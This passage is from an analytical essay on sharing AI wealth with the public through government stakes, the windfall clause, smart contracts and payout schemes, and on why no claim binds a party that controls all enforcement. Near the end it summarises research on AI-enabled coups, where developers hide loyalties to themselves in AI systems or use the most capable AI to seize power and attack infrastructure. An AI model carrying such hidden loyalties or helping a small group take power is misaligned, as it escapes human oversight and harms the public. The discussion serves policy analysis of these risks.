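The administration has moved much faster when buying shares in individual companies. In 2025 the Commerce Department demanded 10% of Intel, the chip maker, as it wound up a Biden-era grant. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, under the terms Intel announced at the time. Schena counts 30 such deals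 since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total.

So the U.S. government can acquire a large stake in an important technology company without waiting for Congress to design a fund. But these holdings are a poor precedent for sharing the proceeds, because any income goes back to the government with no purpose set in advance, and no American has a personal claim to it.

### Would a state with shares regulate less?

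The main objection to these plans comes from Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. They also want the public to share the wealth and influence the technology, but they expect a government that owns shares in AI companies to protect its investment. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's Nvidia stake would double in value, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would have similar reasons to weaken regulation and suppress competition.

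They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy, and American public pension funds, whose duty to earn returns has outweighed any wish to steer companies. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because the billionaires expect favourable policy worth more than the shares in return. Zuckerman similarly suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

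This incentive grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a safety law would reduce the value of AI companies by $1 trillion. A fund that owned half of them would lose $500 billion. If it paid out 5% of its value each year, the annual payout would fall by $25 billion, or about $73 per American. If the fund owned only 5% of the companies, the payout would fall by about $7 per person. A politician might have to explain a $73 loss to voters, but would hardly need to explain a $7 one.

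The senator's programme contains this conflict. After the November elections, in *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do*, he called for a moratorium on AI data centres and a pause in advanced AI development. Either would probably reduce the value of his fund and the payments from it.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would pursue the two goals separately. To share the wealth, they favour taxes such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy that data centres use. To influence the technology, they want governments to run their own AI models, which private companies would have to match or beat. Switzerland already has one, called Apertus, although Sanders and Schneier concede it does not seriously compete with the leading commercial models on performance.

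Taxing AI companies instead of owning shares in them would not remove the government's conflict of interest. A government that taxes data centres' electricity earns more when they use more, and the United States already taxes corporate profits at 21%. Owning shares probably creates a stronger conflict, because share prices respond at once to profits that investors expect years from now, but the difference is one of degree. A government also has to collect a tax every year, which is a serious weakness if an AI company might one day be strong enough to refuse to pay.

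Supporters of public stakes could propose that the government give up its voting power, as it largely did with Intel. That would keep officials from interfering in the companies, but it would not answer Nathan Sanders and Schneier's objection, because non-voting shares earn the government just as much money. The government would also lose the power to block dangerous decisions, which is half of the senator's case for owning shares.

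A broad index fund is a better answer. A government that owned a little of every large company would have less reason to favour AI developers, and it might gain from rules that helped their customers or competitors. But an index is less diversified than it looks. According to Zuckerman, seven technology companies that have invested heavily in AI make up about a third of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022. If those seven fell by 30% and nothing else changed, the index would fall by about 10%. Invesco's *AI in sovereign portfolios*, a survey of state investors, likewise treats a broad index as a large bet on a few companies. The public fund would also have to sell most of its donated AI shares to move into an index, which would weaken the public's insurance against AI driving down wages.

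Wilkins and Tucker defend public equity more directly. For them, the issue is whether the public gets a meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They fault the Trump administration for taking its stakes with little or no public discussion, but do not object to the stakes themselves. They point out that governments elsewhere own all or part of companies such as Renault, Volkswagen and British Steel, and argue that this ownership has limited how many jobs move abroad. Volkswagen is an awkward example because the German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the votes and had seats on the supervisory board throughout the years when the company cheated on diesel emissions tests.

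Still, a government without shares may also regulate lightly. Trump has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal limits on AI, though his government owns very little of the industry. The objection matters most for a government that would otherwise have regulated firmly. The Sanders bill tries to protect such a government by letting the fund's directors put public safety above profit. But Congress, which makes the laws on AI, would also decide how to spend the dividend, so independent commissioners would only partly solve the problem.

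### The state as a possible controller

Everything so far assumes a government that voters can remove and courts can restrain. But the controller might be the government itself.

If an AI company pulls ahead, the state is a good choice to hold the public's stake. Unlike a small shareholder, it has its own courts, police and army to protect that stake, and the directors it appoints to the company's board might learn early that managers were planning to ignore the law.

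But if the government ends up controlling the AI, the public's claim is held by the party it was supposed to constrain. Under the Sanders bill, citizens would not own the shares themselves, so Congress could end their payments by not appropriating the money, without having to confiscate anything.

The stake could even help a government to become the controller. Having half the votes and a large group of directors in every leading developer would help a president who wanted AI systems to serve him personally. The limits on dismissing commissioners and on party membership, and the requirement to publish the commission's votes every quarter, are meant to prevent that, but they work only while a court can make the president obey them. Bostrom's open investment model aims to avoid a similar danger. A law that took half the company for the state would go against the purpose of the host government's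 promise not to nationalise it, even if every foreign shareholder kept some shares.

Non-voting shares are more attractive in this respect because they give the government income without control. But the government would then have no directors who might notice a company preparing to defy the law. It could instead divide the shares among several funds, perhaps those of the American states, so that no single official controls all the votes. Or Congress could record citizens as the owners and hire a fund to manage their shares. A later government could still cancel the shares, but it would have to take them from each named owner.

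### People in other countries

The Sanders bill is based on the idea that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity and must benefit all humanity, yet it would make payments only in the United States. It would also cost foreigners money, because issuing new shares to the Treasury would dilute existing shareholders. These include SoftBank of Japan and the Emirati investors who, according to Nairametrics, joined OpenAI's latest funding round. Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, so Norwegians would very probably help pay for an American dividend. OpenAI's proposal also focuses on the United States, although, according to The Decoder, it acknowledges that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

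Some governments are buying stakes of their own. In November Britain's Sovereign AI fund helped finance Fractile, a chip designer valued at more than £5 billion, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. European Union officials are planning a fund of up to €50 billion for European AI and quantum computing companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Russian by The Insider in *ЕС создаст фонд на €50 млрд для рискованных вложений в европейские компании*. They have not decided how to finance it, but hope to attract up to €6 from private investors for every euro of public money. A €50 billion fund would amount to about €111 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

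Both funds back domestic companies, so they pay off only if those companies do well. Buying into the leading American developers is more direct but expensive. Humain, a Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February, an amount most poorer countries could not afford.

A foreign state has one advantage over the American government as a shareholder, because it is less likely to control the AI developers it invests in. Its shares belong to a separate party with its own diplomats, courts and perhaps army. But it would hold them under American law, and the American government could freeze them, as Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

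## The case for payouts that execute themselves

Most of the schemes described so far require someone to make a decision every year. A board has to declare the dividend on an AI company's shares, and under the Sanders bill Congress would have to appropriate the money before any American received it. A *self-executing payout* is a transfer triggered by a preset rule, without a new decision by the payer. Its supporters want to fix the rule while the payer still needs other people's goodwill, so that nobody can vote to keep the money when it is due. Alaska wrote a formula for its oil dividend into law with a similar hope.

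Lawyers can write such a rule into a contract, or programmers can write it into software that holds the money and sends it. A contract can cover anything a court can reach, but the company's officers still have to make the payment. The software can make the payment without them, but only from what it already holds.

### The windfall clause

The best-developed contract of this kind is the windfall clause. Nick Bostrom first proposed it, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out the details in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company voluntarily signs a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and use it for the good of humanity. The company owes little or nothing unless its profits become enormous.

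The contract measures profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It uses a share because a profit that would be exceptional today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. O'Keefe and colleagues treat 1% of gross world product as the rough point at which a windfall begins, and they found no company in history that had reached it. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

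| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Owed on a profit of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2,412 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2,320 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Divided equally among the 8.2 billion people alive today, that is about $60 each.

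The clause yields far less at lower profits. A company that earned $200 billion when gross world product was $120 trillion would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $800 million. O’Keefe and colleagues want these small early payments mainly because the distributor would learn to handle money before the sums became huge, and because a company that had already paid for several years would struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

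### Why directors could sign

Directors cannot give away shareholders' money as they please. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts allow corporate donations if they are reasonable. As a guide, the courts look at the limit on federal tax deductions for corporate giving, which O'Keefe and colleagues put at 10% of taxable income. A company deep in the top two brackets would owe much more than 10%.

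They reply that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors sign it. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. If those payments were certain, they would be worth about $65 billion in 2019, discounted at 10% a year. At a 1% chance, they would be worth about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, an absurd salary for a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but nobody could have known they would be worth so much when the board approved them.

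The argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the company had a 20% chance of owing the same payments, starting ten years after signing, the same method would put the expected cost at about $340 billion, which no board could present as ordinary philanthropy. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies will be less willing to sign once they have a clear prospect of a windfall, and call the project time-sensitive. But directors who signed early would bind their successors fairly well. A shareholder who sued years later to stop the payments would probably lose, because Delaware courts very rarely take contractual rights away from an innocent third party.

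### When the company refuses to pay

O'Keefe and colleagues close several loopholes. If a company moved its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the whole group's profits. If it paid everything out to shareholders first, it would break the law, because a company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. But counting the sale price protects the distributor only if the price reflects future profits, which it may not if buyers doubt them.

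A company might also break the contract. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, argues that this would usually be cheaper than paying. Suppose the company in the example owes $488 billion and thinks a court is 60% likely to make it pay in full. If it refuses and spends $1 billion on lawyers, its expected loss is about $294 billion, or $194 billion less than it owes.

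The chance of losing in court might be well below 60%. English judges do not award damages for losses they consider "remote speculation", and a judge sceptical about AI might treat a future windfall that way until it arrived. Judges can order a company to do what it promised, but they seldom do so when the promise was to pay money, and they would not make a company break a sale to a buyer who had acted in good faith. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends writing express prohibitions and duties of good faith into the contract, so that a company cannot deliberately frustrate it.

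A more promising suggestion in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* is to promise shares instead of cash. English courts regard some shares as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand those over. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a similar version, in which the distributor holds bonds that can be converted into shares only once the company earns windfall profits. A company could go further and issue the shares when it signed, with a trustee holding them until the clause was triggered. The distributor would then not need a court order to get them, and the clause would become a form of advance distribution.

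None of this helps much against a company that can defy the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a company owing windfall payments would be among the most powerful agents in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts that work well and have a wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's lawyers, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. In a shorter version of *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that the clause alone probably cannot deal with a company that deliberately breaks its commitments.

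So the clause is only partly self-executing. It fixes in advance how much the company owes, which leaves much less to argue about, but someone at the company still has to send the money.

### Would competing developers sign, and stay?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to examine whether companies racing to build powerful AI would gain from signing such a clause. It adapts a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's *s* is the chance that the world avoids a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

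If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity, so a company with an *e* of 0.5 considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and everyone knows that the leader is ahead in capability by 0.2. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if the leader wins. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.2 lower, so it can expect a payoff of about *s* − 0.2 if it overtakes and 0.5 × *s* if it accepts defeat. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is 0.4 or less, so the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

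Now suppose each company has pledged half the prize to good causes if it wins, and both regard a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Winning is worth 0.9 (the half the winner keeps, plus 0.8 of the half it gives away). Losing is worth 0.65, because the loser also values the donation. The gap between winning and losing falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the runner-up has less reason to take risks and the leader can raise its safety to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it has pledged half the prize.

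Bova and colleagues find that companies often do better by signing a clause than by having none, even before anyone knows who is ahead. In their standard case of two companies with an enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize, as long as they consider donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous and the clause more attractive. The clause would take effect only once all the companies had signed, so that none would hold out for others to go first.

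Once they learn who is ahead, most companies in the model still prefer the clause to having none, though the leader would like a weaker one. Bova and colleagues therefore call an early clause credible. But a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can be fully safe and still win. Its expected payoff is 1 without the clause and 0.9 with it, so it would rather leave. A company with a decisive AI advantage would presumably be in that position.

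The model also ends when someone wins, and assumes that the winner pays. A company that has won safely no longer needs its rivals' restraint, and would be better off by 0.1 if it kept everything. Bova and colleagues recognise this as the largest worry about credibility, but reply that companies have so much to gain from a clause that they have a powerful incentive to find ways to bind themselves. That is a reason to look for such a method, and some people think software provides one.

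### How a smart contract pays

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers, which follow shared rules about which changes are valid. A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger. It can hold the ledger's own currency and moves that currency only as its code allows.

Suppose an AI company wants to guarantee a payment to the public if its profits pass 1% of gross world product. Its programmers write this rule as a program and put it on Ethereum, a large blockchain whose currency is ether. The company sends ether to the program's address. Unless the programmers gave themselves special powers over the program, the company can't take the ether back, because no password exists for that address.

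The program can read only what is on the ledger, so it can't look up the company's profits. An outside source, which programmers call an oracle, has to post the figure there. Somebody, perhaps one of the people waiting for payment, also has to send the program a message telling it to run. Every computer that keeps the ledger then runs the same code on the same posted figure. If the figure is above the threshold, each computer subtracts ether from the program's balance and adds it to the recipients' balances.

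The main appeal of this method is that the company never has to approve the payment. It works for ether because ether exists only as entries on the ledger, so changing the entries transfers the ether itself. Shares and buildings exist outside the ledger, so changing its record of who should own them does not transfer them.

### The DAO reversal

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker found a fault in its code and began draining its ether. The code allowed the withdrawals, so under the ledger's rules the ether now belonged to the attacker. Friendly hackers used similar methods to move some of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Fortune (2016) describes this as essentially stealing the money back.

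The investors' best hope of recovering the rest was for the people running Ethereum to change the ledger. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the system's development, said that neither it nor any other single body could make that decision (Wilcke, 2016, *To fork or not to fork*). Developers prepared new software anyway, and the miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger, could choose whether to run it. On 20 July roughly 85% of them did, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016).

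The new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker and the friendly hackers into a recovery contract, from which investors could reclaim their money. In doing so, the participants made a one-off exception to their own rules. The Ethereum Foundation's technical specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, describes a transfer from a list of accounts, and everyone else's transactions stood. Fortune overstates the change when it calls it a "full rollback" of the malicious transactions.

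Nobody had to accept the change. A minority kept running the old ledger, on which the attacker still owned the ether, and stood by the ledger's "immutability" in the Ethereum Classic declaration of independence. But the foundation put its resources behind the changed ledger, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016). The changed ledger's currency kept the name ETH and has since been worth far more than the old one's.

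The DAO's code had allowed the transfer, but within about five weeks most of the people running Ethereum had agreed to reverse it. Paul Dylan-Ennis, a Dublin lecturer quoted in The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, concludes that "the social layer can ultimately overturn the technical one" if there is strong enough consensus. A smart contract binds the person who pays into it only for as long as enough other people keep running the version of the ledger that contains it. It therefore constrains an ordinary company, which would have to persuade thousands of strangers to change the ledger in its favour, but not a controller that can persuade, pay or force them to do so.

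Anyone designing a self-executing payout therefore has to protect the measurement that triggers it, any asset outside the ledger, and the machines that run the rule.

### Measuring the trigger

A windfall clause depends on the company's own accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company might hold down its profits by buying equipment it does not need. They consider using the company's stock-market value instead, because managers could not depress it without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. A controller could avoid both measures by taking the company private and using its AI to make things for itself instead of selling them.

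A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how hard it is to keep even a simple trigger fixed. Microsoft would lose its rights to use OpenAI's technology commercially once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the test for AGI changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. Under a 2023 agreement, according to press reports, AGI meant systems capable of earning the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, which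 Willison takes to mean that the clause is dead.

There is no sign that either company cheated. They were the only parties to the contract, so they could rewrite it whenever both wanted to. The public would need a representative who had also signed the contract and could block any change.

The best remedy for bad measurement is to name several independent judges in advance and use the median of their answers. If five organisations each report a company's profits to a smart contract, someone who wants to falsify the result has to corrupt three of them. But all five may be relying on the same false accounts. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* points out another weakness of expert panels: a developer would insist on appointing people who doubted that AI would ever produce a windfall. The surest trigger is a fixed date, such as 1 January 2030, because nobody can falsify it. But a promise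 to pay on that date, with or without a windfall, is much more expensive, so a company would probably agree to pay much less.

### Assets outside the ledger

Suppose an AI company issues digital tokens that each represent one of its shares, and a smart contract sends one to every citizen. The citizens' tokens are safe on the ledger, but if the company's official share register still lists the founders, the founders will get the dividends and cast the votes until a court orders otherwise. Tokens that represent a data centre are weaker still, because a transfer on Ethereum won't make guards who work for the person controlling the site let the new owners in.

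For shares, the best remedy is to make the ledger itself the official register. Since 2017, Delaware has allowed companies to keep their share records on a blockchain. A transfer on the ledger then transfers the share itself, and the company has no second list to use instead. But this depends on Delaware law, and the directors still decide whether to pay a dividend.

Companies could avoid relying on the law by paying into the contract in advance, in a currency that exists only on the ledger, such as ether. No company can freeze ether, but the firms that issue digital dollars can usually freeze them, so a government that can give orders to the issuer can stop the payout. The larger problem is that few companies could set aside enough cash while they were still paying for data centres. A tenth of Anthropic was worth $150 billion when it first sold shares. The ether also wouldn't gain value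 just because an AI company did, so the public would have a payment that was hard to stop but would have given up its share in the gains from AI, which was the reason for the scheme.

The data centre has no comparable remedy. Bostrom's proposal for a shut-off that several countries control together comes closest, because it acts on the machines themselves. Those countries could stop the machines if the public went unpaid. That threat might deter a controller from withholding payment, but the shut-off could not make the machines work for the public.

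### The machines that run the rule

The DAO's investors recovered their money because most miners agreed to help. Since 2022 Ethereum has relied instead on validators, who put up ether as a deposit. Whoever controls two thirds of the deposits can decide which version of the ledger becomes final. A controller with enough money could buy that much ether, or a government could pressure the companies that hold it for their customers.

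The obvious precaution is to run the rule on a ledger whose machines belong to many unrelated people in many countries, each with savings on it. They would have good reason to resist a change that made everyone's balance less secure. Some researchers also want the machines' AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. If a controller took over most of the machines, the remaining owners could keep the old ledger going, as the minority did in 2016.

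But they would need electricity and a network to do it, and a controller able to override states could probably cut off both. Even a ledger that survived intact would deliver only ether. People can live on ether today because shopkeepers, landlords and currency exchanges accept it. If the controller owned most of the farms, factories and power stations, recipients would depend on its willingness to accept ether, and it could refuse without touching the ledger.

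## The case that no claim binds a controller of all enforcement

Sceptics of advance distribution think shares, public stakes and self-executing payouts all have the same weakness, because each needs someone to make the controller respect it. Their argument has three steps.

1. A payer honours a claim only if it wants to, or if someone can compel it.
2. A controller of all enforcement faces nobody who can compel it.
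3. Such a controller therefore honours a claim only if it wants to, just as it would keep a promise only if it wanted to.

A controller of all enforcement would pay a claim only if it wanted to, whether out of kindness, habit or self-interest. The same is true of automatic payouts, because a controller that could switch off the machines running a smart contract would be choosing to pay by leaving them on.

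The second step is close to a definition, because someone whom others could compel would not control all enforcement. The argument is therefore hard to refute, but it is easy to overrate because it leaves open whether anyone could ever control all enforcement. It also leaves open whether a controller might be more willing to honour a share register than a promise, even if nobody could force it to honour either.

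### Hobbes on promises to subjects

Thomas Hobbes made much the same argument about kings in 1651. In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* (Standard Ebooks), he considers a people who give a ruler supreme power on condition that he keeps certain promises. If they accuse him of breaking one and he denies it, no judge has authority over both sides, so the dispute "returns therefore to the sword again". Hobbes writes that promises are "but words and breath" and protect people only as far as the ruler's own forces uphold them.

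Hobbes thought property was no safer, because the sovereign makes the rules of ownership and could change them. He also thought it made little difference if a ruler signed away particular rights while remaining sovereign, because whoever keeps supreme power keeps everything that goes with it. But he thought a ruler who gives away command of the army keeps his courts "in vain", since nobody will carry out their judgments. On this view, a controller that gave away 40% of an AI company's shares could take them back, but giving away 40% of its armed machines would change who could compel whom.

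Hobbes argued that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on theirs. A controller whose machines did all the work and fighting would have no such reason for restraint.

### Why the stronger side cannot make a deal

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu argued that rulers and citizens often cannot strike a bargain that would benefit both, because no outside body can enforce a deal with whoever holds political power. He was replying to a political version of the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whoever starts with the legal rights. The political version predicts that rulers and citizens will also agree on efficient policies and split the gains. But a ruler who promises low taxes to attract investment can raise them once the factories exist. And if citizens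 offered to pay him to step down, he would have no power to collect the money afterward. Founders of an AI company would face the same difficulty if the public offered them a guaranteed fortune in return for giving up control.

A laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly supports this theory. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players could commit, and even if they first had to redistribute political power. This is evidence that ways to commit help when they exist, but it is little evidence about whether anyone could create one that would bind a controller, since players in a laboratory cannot overpower the experimenter.

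The political scientist Powell (2006) sets out the general form of the problem in *War as a Commitment Problem*. He asks why two states that know each other's strength would fight, when fighting destroys some of what they want and both would do better to divide it peacefully. In his model, the benefits arrive over time, and neither state can bind itself to a future division. Each can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the total. The amount each could lock in changes as one side grows stronger.

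The rising side has to persuade the other side not to attack while the other side still can. It can hand over everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise that it will later take less than its new power allows. If power shifts far and fast enough, the most the rising side can credibly offer is worth less than what the other side could seize now, so the other side attacks. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars. It can also occur in a working democracy, where one Congress cannot bind the next.

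### A promise of 40 and a transfer of 40

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI. Suppose an AI company will produce benefits worth 100, with 25 coming before power shifts and 75 afterwards. Before the shift, the public can secure 60 of the 100 by having the state take over the company, which would waste 20 and leave the founders with 20. After the shift, the founders control all enforcement and can secure 70 of the remaining 75. The public can secure only the other 5, perhaps from land the founders do not think worth taking.

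The founders offer the public all of the first 25 and, later, 40 of the remaining 75 if the state leaves the company alone. The public would end up with 65 instead of 60 and the founders with 35 instead of 20, so both sides would gain.

But once power has shifted, the founders can keep the promise and get 35, or break it and get 70. If they break it, the public gets 25 + 5 = 30. A public that foresees this will refuse the offer and take over the company, even though the takeover wastes 20. No promise of more than 5 is credible, because the founders could take anything above that.

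Powell's condition for a breakdown, leaving aside that people value later benefits less than earlier ones, is:

Rise in what the founders can secure > Total − (what the founders can secure now + what the public can secure now)

With these numbers, the left side is 70 − 20 = 50, and the right side is 100 − (20 + 60) = 20. The shift in power is larger than the gain from avoiding a takeover, so the deal collapses.

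Now suppose the founders transfer the 40 in advance, as shares entered in the company's register. If they can cancel the shares after the shift at no cost, the public's fallback is still 5, and the transfer has achieved nothing that the promise did not. It helps only as far as it raises the fallback:

| What the public can secure after the shift | What it gets in total by waiting | Better than taking 60 now? |
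|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | No |
| 15 | 40 | No |
| 35 | 60 | The same |
| 40 | 65 | Yes |

The fallback might rise to 15 if the transfer included data centres worth 10 that the public guarded and could run by itself. It would have to reach 35, seven times its original level, for the public to be no worse off by waiting.

Shares can even do harm in this example, because people who believe their shares are worth 40 may give up the chance to secure 60 and end up with 30. A plain promise is less likely to mislead them, because people know promises get broken.

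The founders might also keep their promise if they would lose enough by breaking it. Suppose the public could not run the machines itself but could stop enough of them to destroy 35 of the founders' 70, as Bostrom's shared shut-off is meant to allow. The founders would then have 35 whether they kept the promise or broke it, so the promise of 40 would be just believable. The public's own fallback would still be only 5, and the founders would have to believe that the public would carry out its threat.

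### Sudden shifts and gradual ones

Much depends on how fast power shifts. In one version of the model, if both states are patient, a state fights when its rival's chance of winning a war is about to jump by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points. A country whose rival gains two points a year has no such reason to attack, and an AI developer that gained power as slowly might never provoke a takeover.

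The public could still lose from a gradual shift. Powell describes a model by James Fearon in which states bargain over territory that also brings military strength. If each small concession weakens a state only slightly, the state never fights. Each time, its rival demands just enough to make conceding as bad as fighting, and its territory keeps shrinking. A public facing a patient AI company might likewise accept one reduction in its rights after another, without ever reaching a point where resisting was clearly better than conceding.

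Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, is more hopeful. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war if the two sides can negotiate over whatever determines their future power. States have done this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. For AI, this suggests that the public should bargain over chips, weapons and command of the machines as well as dividends. In the example, an agreement that kept the founders' later power at 35 instead of 70 would do more for the public than shares worth 40 that the founders could cancel. But someone would have to monitor the founders' compliance and detect any cheating while they could still be stopped.

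### Why rulers have needed other people

All of this assumes that a controller could exist. No human ruler has ever been able to compel everyone personally, and some philosophers have concluded that government always rests on some kind of consent. In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A tyrant's own strength "can reach but a small way", so the rest of his power depends on people who believe they ought to obey him or who think that others will.

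Hume's argument is an objection to the second step. A ruler needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to confiscate property and may well do so if their own families would lose from it.

The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled when citizens will resist a ruler in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). The ruler faces two groups of citizens and survives as long as one of them supports him. He can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, which then has no reason to resist. He behaves well only if both groups agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and both resist it, whichever group is the victim. Weingast thought a constitution could supply that agreement. Equal shares for every citizen might help similarly, since anybody could see if the government cancelled them. But a ruler could still cancel half the shares and double the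 value of the rest.

The public's protection depends heavily on how many people a ruler needs to help him cancel its claims. Suppose honouring those claims would cost him $1 trillion a year. If he needed a million soldiers and officials to cancel them, and each demanded $2 million a year, he would have to pay $2 trillion, so honouring the claims would be cheaper. If he needed only 1,000 people, he could pay each of them $100 million a year, or $100 billion altogether, and keep the other $900 billion.

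### How AI could replace them

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power to a handful. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to fight and officials to keep the state running. AI systems able to do both jobs would not have to share the misgivings of the people they replaced. The paper describes three routes. A head of state or of a company could have AI systems built to obey him personally, and install them in the army and the civil service. Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that other institutions then adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks and design weapons.

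The argument seems strong for any country whose army consisted mostly of machines, but it is much weaker for the armies of 2026, which still consist mostly of people. During the transition, engineers, officers and maintenance crews would keep some power to refuse. They also have a selfish reason to use it. A founder who promises to reward them for their help will not need them afterwards, so they face the commitment problem themselves. Their best chance of protecting their position is to refuse to build machines that obey one person. It would help if enough of them understood this and acted together.

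*Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a forum post prompted by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, argues that the number of people needed for political disruption is already falling. Such models let small groups attack important digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise, and a group that acts at the right moment might not need overwhelming force. But the post expects other developers, and eventually open models, to reach similar capabilities. If many groups have such tools, more of them could attempt a coup, but each would find it harder to control all enforcement afterwards. Disrupting a power grid is also much easier than governing a country. So the post gives more reason to expect instability than a single lasting controller.

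AI systems might also refuse a ruler's orders. If developers trained the systems that ran an army to reject unlawful commands, the ruler would once again depend on guards that could disobey. How those systems were trained, and who could retrain them, would matter as much as the opinions of Hume's praetorians did.

### The intelligence curse

AI could remove both people's power to resist a ruler and his reasons to treat them well. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a state that relies on AI to one that relies on oil revenue. Many oil-rich governments can pay for an army without taxing productive citizens, so they have less need to educate people or keep them content. Most industrial countries, by contrast, needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and countries that gave people schooling and freedom often became richer and stronger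 than their rivals.

If AI did all this work, strikes would lose their force. A government that spent money on its people could fall behind one that spent everything on data centres. A controller with no rivals would not face that pressure, but it would also have no competitive reason to keep its people healthy or educated.

Some governments funded by oil still provide for their citizens. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still pays for schools and hospitals out of a large public budget. But Norwegians can vote a government out, and workers support the pensioners in Trammell and Ho's example partly because they expect to grow old and have parents of their own. These explanations suggest that states can care for people whose labour they don't need, as long as the decision belongs to voters who would suffer if the state stopped. Under a controller, the decision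 would not belong to those voters. That leaves either a controller that has its own reason to pay or a world in which nobody becomes a controller, and supporters of advance distribution have arguments for both.

### Honouring the claims might cost almost nothing

A very rich controller might keep paying because it would hardly notice the expense. Giving $50,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $410 trillion, more than three times the world's current annual output of roughly $120 trillion. The payments would take about 34% of world output if AI raised it tenfold, and about 0.34% if AI raised it a thousandfold, which is a smaller share than many people now give to charity. A controller that cared about people even slightly would probably pay that.

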